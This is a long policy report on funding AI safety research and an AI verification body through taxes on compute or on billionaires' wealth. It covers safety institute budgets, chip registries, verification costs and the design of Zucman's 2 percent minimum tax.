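# Paying for AI safety research and verification through taxes on extreme wealth or compute

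## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and testable, including the independent evaluation of models. Donors, AI companies and a few governments currently fund it. If states agree on binding rules for AI, they will also need funding for a verification body to check whether developers or other states follow the rules, for example by auditing models or counting the specialised chips that run them.

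One proposal is to fund AI safety research and verification with a new tax, reserving part of the proceeds for them by law. The tax could fall on very large fortunes or on compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. A common design for the wealth tax is a minimum tax, which tops up what a very rich person pays in tax each year to a set share of their wealth. A compute tax might be based on chips, electricity, operations performed or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that companies usually bill by.

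A wealth tax would apply to the heir to a supermarket chain as well as the founder of an AI company, while a compute tax would apply even to an AI company that has never made a profit. Most politicians who want either tax want to spend the money on something other than AI safety, such as job training or cash payments to citizens. So evidence that a tax could raise enough money is not evidence that the money would go to AI safety, or vice versa.

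### The basic terms, with an invented levy

Suppose a country charges two cents for every hour that an AI chip runs in its data centres. The chip-hour is the tax base, meaning the thing taxed, and two cents is the rate. If the chips run for a total of five billion hours a year, the tax raises 100 million dollars a year.

The law might make AI developers liable for the tax and have data-centre operators collect it, but that doesn't settle who ultimately bears the cost, which economists call the tax's incidence. If developers raise their subscription prices, their customers bear the cost, but if competition prevents this, their shareholders do.

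The 100 million dollars goes into the general budget unless the law earmarks it (reserves it for one purpose). If the law reserves a tenth for a safety institute, the institute gets 10 million dollars. If developers then move a fifth of their computing abroad, it gets 8 million.

A regulatory assessment instead starts from the regulator's budget and divides it among the companies it oversees. In the invented country, a regulator with a budget of 30 million dollars would charge 0.6 cents per chip-hour. If a fifth of the computing left, the charge would rise to 0.75 cents and the regulator would still have its 30 million. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, quote the OECD's definition of taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments". "Unrequited" means that a taxpayer gets nothing in particular in return, whereas a fee covers oversight that the payer's own business makes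 necessary. Their precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which pays for part of its tobacco regulation with fees from tobacco firms. The model suits a body that inspects AI developers. It suits basic safety research less well, and it is hard to see how it could apply to a billionaire whom no AI regulator oversees.

### The reasons for such a tax

The oldest argument is that safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a company works out how to detect that a model is deceiving its testers and publishes the method, its competitors and people who never buy an AI product are safer too. The company pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does less of this work than society would want. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that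 AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety.

A lopsided ratio doesn't prove that the smaller number is too small. For that one needs an estimate of what safety spending is worth, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supplies one. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how a person who cares only about people alive today would divide income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

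s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the effectiveness of the spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones thinks a value of at least 0.01 is plausible. The risk itself is δ, which he puts at 1 percent over two decades. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is roughly 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent, so spending close to 2 percent of national income every year could be justified. When Jones runs his fuller model with many different values for the uncertain quantities, the average is above 8 percent.

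The value of η is doubtful because nobody has measured how far a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it. Jones also relies on a comparison with Covid-19, on which the United States "spent" about 4 percent of GDP, but that figure is output lost to reduced economic activity, which is different from spending on research grants. The calculation makes a good case that the right budget is far above the present one, but it doesn't show what the money would buy.

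The labs may not be able to fix this themselves. Jones describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab decides to stay in the race because it would go on without that lab, which may be more careful than its rivals. Charging all the labs at once would at least remove the fear of being the only one to pay, though only within the tax authority's jurisdiction.

The argument that whoever creates a risk should pay for it goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who observed in 1920 that a factory's prices leave out the damage its smoke does to the neighbours. Economists call such damage an externality, and a tax equal to the damage would add it to the price. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk from frontier AI as a possible externality, since developers collect the gains while everyone bears the risk. They also concede that any estimate of its probability or harm is speculative,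 and setting the rate of a Pigouvian tax requires such an estimate.

Another weakness of the analogy with pollution is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, while the danger from training an AI model depends on what already exists. The first company to reach a new level of capability may create a serious risk and the tenth may add little, yet both would pay the same flat price per chip-hour. This matters a good deal if the aim is to discourage dangerous training, but less if the aim is to pay for inspectors, because then, as Faivre and Cen point out, the rate only has to bring in enough to cover the oversight.

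Another argument starts from the concentration of AI's gains. Brookings' *Future tax policy* estimates, based on 2023 data, that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, so AI that replaces workers would also reduce the government's income. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* adds that, as a matter of justice, companies owe the public a share of the proceeds because they trained their models on the public's data, often without consent. This argument leads most directly to a tax on fortunes, but it offers the least support for funding AI safety, since people persuaded by it will more naturally send the money to displaced workers than to a laboratory that tests models.

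Faivre and Cen similarly divide the purposes of an AI tax into three: correcting harmful activity by pricing it, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and funding regulatory capacity. The third is closest to this proposal. Several American states have passed AI laws that depend on people who can monitor models and investigate violations, but Faivre and Cen report that the laws do not themselves fund that work.

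The public-good argument supports public spending on safety research from any source, including the general revenue that pays for courts and weather forecasts. Faivre and Cen favour a levy on the AI sector because yearly appropriations change with political priorities, whereas a levy would raise money as long as the sector exists. They add that in the United States, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs a supermajority in practice. Both points have some force, but they support the tax more than they support spending the revenue on safety research. If the revenue flows into the general budget, safety research still has to compete for the same yearly appropriations.

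### Who has proposed what

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, people worried about AI catastrophe were already outlining such taxes in online posts. One scheme multiplied the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) by the quantity of its training data and taxed developers on anything above a threshold. Developers would owe a very large sum for a large language model but almost nothing for a small program that spots skin cancer. Another scheme would have taxed the profits from AI and given grants to non-profit safety researchers, partly to replace safety jobs that might disappear as investment fell. Both were meant mainly to slow AI development. Revenue was a secondary benefit, and safety research was only one of its possible uses, along with others such as a universal basic income.

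Academic tax lawyers came at the subject from another side. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture given at Marquette University in September 2024, took up the general question in its title. The most developed scheme with safety research at its centre is that of Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, in a draft called *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Its abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, lists four mechanisms, and Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, goes through them in a review:

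- Companies would get tax credits for verifiable spending on safety, such as research on whether systems behave as intended or tests against deliberate attack. The model is the US credit for developing drugs against rare diseases.
- Buyers would get a credit for choosing AI products that meet recognised safety standards, much as buyers of electric cars have done.
- Developers who fall short of the standards would pay escalating penalties, and would have to return earlier tax benefits if their systems caused serious failures.
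- The money from the penalties would pay for independent safety research and for better safety benchmarks.

This scheme is an ingenious way to change what companies do, but it looks like a shaky way to fund independent research. The two credits cost the treasury money, and only the penalties bring any in. If the penalties work, companies comply and the research fund loses its income. Narotzki also reports difficulties acknowledged in the draft: there is no accepted measure of AI safety, tax officials lack the expertise to judge companies' claims, and firms might move abroad.

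Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*, apparently the published version of the same work, has three mechanisms. Public safety programmes would be funded by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. The article also makes a political case for credits, arguing that a US government intent on winning an AI race with China leaves little room for rules that burden American firms. On this view, policy should make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Anyone who accepts that will be wary of a compute charge, because it makes all AI development more expensive in the country that levies it.

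Jones put the compute version most plainly, asking on the last page of a 2025 work whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Jones repeated the idea to Gilson without specifying a tax rate or who would receive the money. Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation gives a little more detail in a Project Syndicate commentary, *Taxing AI to serve public good* (2025). O'Neil suggests taxing energy, chips or computing time, and compares the levy with the US petrol tax that pays for highways. AI safety research is one of six possible uses he lists for the revenue, alongside open-source AI models and mental health protections.

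Gan studies an alternative that needs no tax, in which a regulator requires an AI lab to reserve a share of its compute for safety research. A loose precedent is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to the safety of superintelligent AI. The question of who bears the burden arises here too, because the reserved compute must come either from paying customers or from research on stronger models. In Gan's baseline, the lab loses less by taking it from customers if more than about 63.5 percent of its compute could serve them once the push for stronger models is over. However, such a rule keeps the work inside the labs and by itself provides nothing for outside evaluators or a verification body.

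The relevant proposal on extreme wealth, Damluji's *The Contribution of Wealth* (2024), does not mention AI. It starts from an estimate that a yearly 2 percent tax on billionaires would raise about 250 billion dollars worldwide, a third of it from North America and 0.4 percent from sub-Saharan Africa. Damluji would use those proportions to set each country's fair share of the cost of global public goods, such as protection against pandemics. Countries could raise their share however they liked, without taxing billionaires more. If the formula were applied to an international verification body with a budget of 100 million dollars, North America would owe about 33 million and sub-Saharan Africa 400,000.

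Politicians have gone much further in proposing taxes, but their stated purposes hardly include safety. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres so that Americans would share in AI's economic gains, as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported. Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the equity of the largest AI companies for a public wealth fund, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Tom Steyer, a billionaire candidate for governor of California, wants an AI tax to pay for education, job training and perhaps cash dividends, according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*.

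As of October 2026, there seems to be no detailed plan for a billionaire tax that funds AI safety specifically, with a rate, a reserved share of the revenue and a named recipient. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to fund oversight, but they treat wealth taxes mainly as a way to raise general revenue and redistribute wealth. Damluji links billionaires' wealth to global public goods, with pandemics and the climate in mind. Anyone who wants to fund AI safety through a billionaire tax has to combine parts of proposals designed for other purposes and write a new earmarking clause.

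## How much would AI safety research and verification cost?

Whether a tax would raise enough depends on how much AI safety would cost, and there seems to be no agreed estimate. Annual sums of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion can serve as reference points. Governments currently spend close to the smallest of these.

### What governments spend now

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests powerful AI models before their release, probably has the largest budget of any body of its kind. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to continue its existing operations. For comparison, the same plans give the Met Office, Britain's weather service, £327 million in 2026/27. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's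 *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It isn't clear how quickly the institute will spend the new money. If it spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its yearly budget will rise to about £100 million, or $134 million at the same exchange rate.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. It received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. That brings its current annual funding to about $15 million. The Transformer article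 says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

CAISI may soon get more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. None of this is law, and in mid-November 2026 the US government was still running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026).

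Staff numbers are easier to find than a budget for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a figure of over 40 for the safety unit. The Commission wants 38 more people, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, up from 36 now, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

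The only funding figure available for the EU AI Office is €46.5 million, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes to a think tank. The article compares it with the British institute's initial £100 million, which was not an annual budget, so the €46.5 million may not be one either.

Leaving the EU out, then, the British and American institutes together cost a little over $100 million a year.

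### What donors and companies spend

Philanthropic spending is harder to estimate. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, searched a directory of foundations and estimated that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. About a third, or roughly $17 million a year, went to governance and policy. The $300 million total includes much work unrelated to safety, but omits foreign foundations and rich individuals who give directly. It also stops in 2023, before much of the field's recent growth.

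The AI companies probably spend more on safety than anyone else, but they don't seem to publish a separate, audited figure for it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's ratio of capability to safety spending is an outside estimate. A company would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably book the cost as safety or as product development.

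None of the government figures is an audited account of money spent. DSIT warns that its numbers are a guide and may not match what it ends up spending, and the $10 million for CAISI is the amount Congress made available. The estimate for donors is a few years old, and there is no figure for companies. Any estimate of global spending on AI safety therefore relies on a guess about company spending, which is the largest component.

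### What a verification body would do

An international agreement might cap the compute used to train a model, or require models to pass certain tests before release. Most proposals for checking compliance start with the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them detectable. Access to chips can be denied, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The amount of computing can be measured. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

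One mechanism on their list is an international registry of AI chips. Manufacturers might record each chip as it leaves the factory, and owners would report where it goes. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check a random sample of serial numbers against the register. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes none of the missing ones is about

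0.99ⁿ

which falls to 5 percent when n is 300. The answer is nearly the same whether the site holds 10,000 chips or a million, so this part of the work needn't get much more expensive as data centres grow. But sampling can't find a data centre that nobody declared. For that the body would need customs records, satellite images, electricity data or tips from intelligence services.

Another mechanism is compulsory reporting of the compute used in training, which inspectors can compare with the capacity of the hardware. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent of capacity. If the owner reported only a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would ask what the other 2.5 × 10²⁶ were used for.

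Disclosing what a chip is doing may reveal trade secrets or customers' private data. Sastry and colleagues therefore include privacy-preserving workload monitoring, which identifies the kind of job a chip is doing without revealing the job's contents. For example, inspectors might repeat small random pieces of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. In 2024, some mechanisms for governing compute were at the pilot stage and others still needed fundamental research. A verification budget has to include that research, because states are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't check.

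If the rules covered what models can do as well as how developers train them, the body would also need people who can test models for dangerous abilities. They would need secure facilities where they can handle unreleased models without leaking them.

A government could leave much of this work to private auditors. Transformer reported that a draft American bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have CAISI license and oversee these auditors. Frontier AI companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The companies would presumably pay for the audits, so the government would only have to pay for checking the auditors.

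There seems to be no widely accepted estimate of what verifying an AI agreement would cost. The table sets out a hypothetical budget, in which every number is an assumption, for a small body that monitors a few hundred data centres and about ten leading developers.

| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and analysts | 100 people at $300,000 each, including travel and support | $30 million |
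| Chip registry | 50 people at the same cost, plus $5 million for software | $20 million |
| Secure testing facilities | Two sites at $5 million each | $10 million |
| Computing | 1,000 AI chips rented all year at $2.50 an hour | $22 million |
| Research on new methods | Grants and contracts | $20 million |
| Total | | $102 million |

Doubling the number of inspectors would add $30 million, but computing could add far more. The 100-day run described above uses 240 million chip-hours, so at the same rental price, repeating 1 percent of it would cost $6 million and repeating all of it $600 million. Verification is cheap by government standards if researchers find a method that works with tiny samples. Otherwise, checking even a few training runs could cost more than everything else in the table combined.

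The table's cost estimate for the registry may also be too low, since smugglers would have good reason to defeat it. A rough upper bound is the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million. That covers controls on many technologies besides AI chips, but only for one country.

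### What arms-control inspectorates cost

The usual models for an AI verification body are the agencies that check compliance with weapons treaties. In the mid-2020s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, plus voluntary contributions from some states. About €160 million of the regular budget went to safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The rest paid for other work, including nuclear safety, medicine and administration. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had an annual budget of about €80 million. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty had about $130 million a year, much of it for a worldwide network of more than 300 stations that detect nuclear explosions.

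The three together cost roughly $400 million a year, counting only safeguards at the IAEA. That is about the same as the Senate committee's figure for the American export-control agency alone. By that standard, an AI inspectorate looks affordable. IAEA safeguards cover about 1,300 facilities and other locations, at an average of about €120,000 each, and far fewer data centres could train a frontier model.

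The comparison is reasonable for the hardware. Enriched uranium and advanced AI chips are both physical goods that are hard to make, and owners can declare what they hold and inspectors can count it. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy.

The nuclear comparison works less well for the models that the hardware produces. Unlike plutonium, a stolen or hidden model can be copied. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so an AI agreement would need new thresholds every few years, whereas the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb stays much the same. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and a system built around large data centres would miss them.

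AI has no equivalent of the test-ban network, whose instruments can detect the shock from a nuclear explosion on another continent. A data centre uses a lot of power, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to go inside and see some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets, and people qualified to do this could earn several times as much working for the companies they inspect. An AI inspectorate would therefore probably cost more per site than the IAEA, so nuclear budgets are better evidence of what states have been willing to pay than of what AI inspection would cost.

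### What the three sums would buy

A hundred million dollars a year could roughly double the combined spending of the British and American institutes, bring CAISI up to the level Obernolte has in mind, or pay for the small verification body in the table, but it wouldn't cover two of these at once.

A budget of $1 billion a year would require fewer trade-offs. CAISI could receive its $100 million and the British institute about $134 million, and the EU could employ 160 enforcement staff for about $50 million at the cost per head used in the table. An international inspectorate could receive $400 million, as much as the three arms-control bodies combined. That would leave over $300 million for independent research, roughly what US private foundations gave to AI programmes of every kind over six years.

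Ten billion dollars is more than the $8.8 billion that the Senate committee would give the entire National Science Foundation. Safety research could use this much only if it needed computing on the scale of the AI companies. Half the money would rent about 230,000 chips for a year, enough to train large models in order to study how they go wrong. Ten billion dollars is still far less than Jones's calculation could justify, because 2 percent of US national income is more than $500 billion. But his formula takes the effectiveness of the spending as given, and effectiveness would surely fall if the budget grew faster than the number of people who know how to use it.

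### Could the field spend ten times more?

People are the scarcest resource. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit model testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He suggested temporary "tours of duty". The EU AI Office has had similar trouble, and Transformer found that at least two of its staff had moved to the British institute within a year. Institutes would spend some of any new money outbidding each other for the same people, which does little for safety.

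Around a thousand people were working full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to informal counts. A billion dollars spent entirely on staff at $300,000 each would pay for about 3,300 people. A field that grows by 25 percent a year takes about ten years to become ten times as large. AI safety could grow faster, since many more people in computer security, statistics and ordinary machine learning could learn the work in a year or two, and might do so if the jobs were secure. This is a reason to promise the money well in advance, because scientists won't leave permanent posts for one-year grants.

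Funding also doesn't give a tester the right to inspect models. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies, and no company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and a tenfold budget would not have prevented that. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet the documents accompanying recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list vulnerabilities it found. So a competent, well-funded tester can get a good deal of access without legal powers, at least while the companies find its work useful. A verification body would need a treaty or a statute, because it would have to inspect companies and states that would rather keep it out.

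Funders could, by contrast, spend almost any sum on computing at once. Computing is also what AI companies can most easily contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury is putting in £100 million. Such credits let researchers use finished models, which is enough for many tests but not for experiments that involve retraining a model or looking inside it. They also make the recipient depend on companies it may have to criticise.

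The shortage of people may matter less if AI agents can do more of the experimental work, because money spent on computing would then buy research directly. Someone would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and it would be rash to let the models being tested do the checking.

Increasing spending to a billion dollars over about five years looks manageable, but if the increase came in a single year, most of the extra money would go to chips and higher salaries. A tax that raised a large sum at once would therefore be a poor way to fund the field unless recipients could save what they couldn't yet use. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) already has some freedom to move research money between financial years, and a safety fund would need much more of that freedom.

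## How would a minimum tax on very large fortunes work?

The wealth tax that economists currently discuss most would raise about twenty times the largest of the three reference sums for AI safety. The French economist Gabriel Zucman designed it for Brazil's government when Brazil chaired the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard for ultra-high-net-worth individuals* (Zucman, 2024) proposes that anyone worth more than $1 billion pay at least 2 percent of that wealth in tax every year. The G20 has not adopted the proposal.

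### Who would pay, and how much

Wealth here means the market value of everything a person owns, including shares, houses and paintings, minus debts. Each year the tax office would take 2 percent of it and subtract the income tax and any wealth tax the person had already paid for that year. If W is wealth and P is the tax already paid, then

tax due = 2% × W − P, or zero if P is larger

Suppose a founder is worth $20 billion and has paid $50 million in income tax. A 2 percent minimum tax would require her to pay at least $400 million in total, so she would owe another $350 million. If she had sold enough shares that year to owe $500 million in income tax, she would owe nothing more. An ordinary 2 percent wealth tax would cost her $400 million on top of her income tax either way. Because the minimum tax affects only billionaires who currently pay little, Zucman describes it as a way to strengthen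 the income tax.

P includes only taxes on the founder's own income and wealth, so she can't subtract her company's corporation tax or any property or sales taxes. The threshold also needs care, because a person whose fortune rose from $999 million to $1,001 million could suddenly owe $20 million. Zucman wants to avoid this jump, and suggests that governments collect information on smaller fortunes too. He also considers starting the tax at $100 million.

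A country could meet the standard by passing a wealth tax of at least 2 percent. It could also presume that billionaires earn at least 6 percent of their wealth each year and tax that income at 33 percent, which also comes to about 2 percent of their wealth. The second method may suit countries whose constitutions make wealth taxes difficult. Colombia had a tax of this kind from 1974 to 2021, and Zucman concludes from it that officials need to be able to measure wealth accurately. A third option is a minimum income tax that counts the rise in value of unsold assets, like the 25 percent tax President Biden proposed for Americans worth over $100 million.

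In all three versions, national governments collect the money and decide how to use it. Zucman deliberately leaves the spending to voters, and mentions global public goods, tax cuts and domestic services as legitimate uses.

### Why income tax reaches so little of this wealth

An employee pays income tax on nearly everything she earns, but a founder gains mostly from the rising value of her shares, and most countries tax that gain only when she sells them. If her shares rise from $5 billion to $20 billion and she keeps them, she is $15 billion richer but may have almost no taxable income. She can also have the company reinvest its profits instead of paying dividends. Amazon and Tesla, for example, pay none. When she needs money to live on, she can borrow against her shares, and the loan isn't taxed as income.

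If the company does pay dividends, the founder can receive them through a holding company, which she sets up to own her shares. Most countries don't charge corporation tax on dividends paid to a holding company, and she owes no personal income tax while the money stays there. The United States has penalised this arrangement since the 1930s, so rich Americans avoid tax mainly by not selling their shares.

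Zucman estimates that billionaires pay about 8 percent of their income in personal income tax in the United States, 1.7 percent in France and almost nothing in the Netherlands. Income here includes their share of the profits that their companies keep. The tax averages 0.3 percent of their wealth a year across the three countries. The evidence is limited because only a few countries have allowed researchers to match billionaires with their tax records. Zucman's figure for the total taxes paid by Italian billionaires comes from one man, the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi.

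*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) finds that the wealth of California's billionaires grew by 144 percent from 2023 to 2025, largely because of the AI boom. The wealth of the four richest, who made their money at Google, Meta and Nvidia, grew by 322 percent. They paid about 0.04 percent of their wealth a year in state income tax, or $400 for every million dollars they owned, in addition to federal tax.

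### How much it would raise

Zucman estimates that a minimum tax equal to 2 percent of billionaires' wealth would raise between $200 billion and $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. Forbes put the wealth of the world's billionaires at $14.2 trillion in 2024. If they already pay 0.3 percent of it in tax, bringing them up to 2 percent would raise another 1.7 percent, or $242 billion a year. If evasion and avoidance reduced that by a fifth, $193 billion would remain. Zucman rounds these two figures to get his range. The $250 billion figure that Damluji used to divide the costs of global public goods comes from this range.

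The 0.3 percent is the weakest number because it relies on the assumption that French and Dutch billionaires are typical of all billionaires outside the United States. Using an average also makes the revenue estimate a little too low. If one billionaire pays 4 percent and another with the same wealth pays nothing, their average is 2 percent and the calculation gives no extra revenue, but the second would actually owe the full 2 percent.

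Billionaires have become much richer since 2024. *Taxing billionaires* (Borders, Nicolaides and Zucman, 2025) projected revenue of 0.23 percent of world GDP in 2026, using growth rates that would have taken billionaires' wealth to about $17 trillion. Forbes counted $20.1 trillion (Bernama, *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion As Forbes List Hits Record 3,428*, 2026), but Altrata, a firm that sells data on rich people, found only $15.1 trillion in a census covered by Fortune (2026). The table applies Zucman's method to all three totals.

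| Estimate of billionaires' wealth | Total | Revenue if everyone pays | Revenue if a fifth is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, 2024 | $14.2 trillion | $242 billion | $193 billion |
| Altrata, 2026 | $15.1 trillion | $257 billion | $205 billion |
| Forbes, 2026 | $20.1 trillion | $342 billion | $273 billion |

Two careful lists from the same year differ by $5 trillion, and this changes the revenue by more than Zucman's assumption about evasion does.

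Zucman estimates that extending the tax to fortunes between $100 million and $1 billion would raise another $108 billion to $135 billion, but he warns that these fortunes are less well documented. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Taxation of Multi-Millionaires* estimates that taxing everyone with more than $100 million would raise over $500 billion in total.

AI safety would need very little of this $200 billion. A budget of $1 billion a year is 0.5 percent of it, and $10 billion is 5 percent. Three founders like the one in the example would cover the $1 billion. Elon Musk was worth an estimated $839 billion in March 2026, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*. Two percent of that is $16.8 billion, before subtracting any tax he had already paid.

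The tax wouldn't need to be global to raise enough for a safety budget, either. Borders and colleagues put the wealth of billionaires living in Europe at $3.4 trillion in 2024 and assume that billionaires outside the United States pay 0.25 percent of their wealth in tax. If the billionaires stayed, Europe alone could collect about $60 billion on those figures, or $48 billion after losing a fifth of that. The case for a worldwide tax therefore has to rest on fairness or on preventing departures.

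### Valuing shares in an unlisted AI company

About half of billionaires' wealth is in companies listed on a stock exchange, whose share prices are public. Most of the rest is in private companies, which Zucman would value by comparison with similar listed ones. For instance, if listed companies in an industry are worth 15 times their yearly profits, the tax office would assume the same of a private one. It could also use sales and assets for the comparison, or look at what investors had recently paid for the company's own shares.

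This works well for a supermarket chain, but less well for a young AI company, which may have no profits and hardly any listed competitors. Suppose it sells $10 billion of services a year. If the tax office compares it with ordinary software companies worth 8 times their sales, it is valued at $80 billion. If the tax office instead uses a chip company worth 25 times its sales, the value is $250 billion. A founder who owns a tenth would owe $160 million on the lower valuation and $500 million on the higher one.

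Recent funding rounds are better evidence. But new investors often buy shares that give them their money back before the founders get anything, so multiplying the price by the total number of shares overstates what the founders' shares are worth. Prices also go out of date quickly in a boom. According to Borders and colleagues, Forbes updates them using private trades in a company's shares and the performance of its sector since the last round. Unlike Forbes, a tax office that gets the value wrong may have to defend its figure in court, against a taxpayer who can save hundreds of millions of dollars by winning.

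Tax authorities also have to know who owns the shares. Large multinationals already send them confidential reports on their profits and assets in each country, and Zucman would add the names of anyone who owns more than 1 percent of the company. Only companies with revenue above €750 million have to file these reports, so Zucman suggests lowering the threshold. That would matter for AI, where investors sometimes value companies at many billions of dollars while their revenue is still far below €750 million.

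A harder problem is that owners can influence the evidence of what their companies are worth. Timbeau (2026), in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, a working paper from the French research institute OFCE, argues that they would have an incentive to stay "in the shadow of the market". Selling shares to new investors or listing the company would reveal its value and raise the founder's tax, so she might put off doing either. Zucman proposes valuing listed companies by the same comparisons as private ones, so that listing makes no difference to the tax. This removes the incentive but ignores the best available evidence of a company's value. For an AI company with few real equivalents, the result could be far from its market value.

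### Owners with wealth but little cash

Under a 2 percent minimum tax, a founder with $5 billion of shares in a loss-making AI company and a salary of $300,000 would owe about $100 million a year without the income to pay it. Zucman thinks such problems would be limited, because billionaires' wealth has earned an average of 7.5 percent a year above inflation since the 1980s, well over the tax rate, and because they can borrow from banks.

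The average doesn't help this founder much, because her return is a higher share price and her company has no profits to distribute. She might be able to sell some shares to pay the tax, but private companies often restrict this. Borrowing would work for a few years if the company did well. If the company failed, she would still owe the bank the money she had borrowed to pay tax on wealth she no longer had.

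Governments could let her pay in shares instead. If she has 100 million shares and has paid no other tax, she could hand over 2 million. This would also avoid most disputes over valuation, because 2 percent of her shares is 2 percent of her holding whatever the price. The tax office would still need a valuation to decide whether she was over the threshold and, if she had already paid some income tax, how many fewer shares she owed.

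Shares are an awkward way to fund safety research, however. A laboratory can't pay its staff with them, and the government may have to wait years to sell shares in a private company. In the meantime, it would profit from the success of a company that it also inspects. If the shares went directly to a safety institute, the conflict of interest would be worse, since a damaging report on the company's latest model could reduce the institute's budget. A separate public fund could hold the shares and pay the institute a fixed sum in cash, which would remove most of that conflict.

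### What happens when prices fall

The date on which a government values a fortune can make a large difference to the tax owed. Jeff Bezos lost $29 billion between late January and March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). His minimum tax would have been $580 million lower if his fortune had been valued at the end of that period instead of the beginning.

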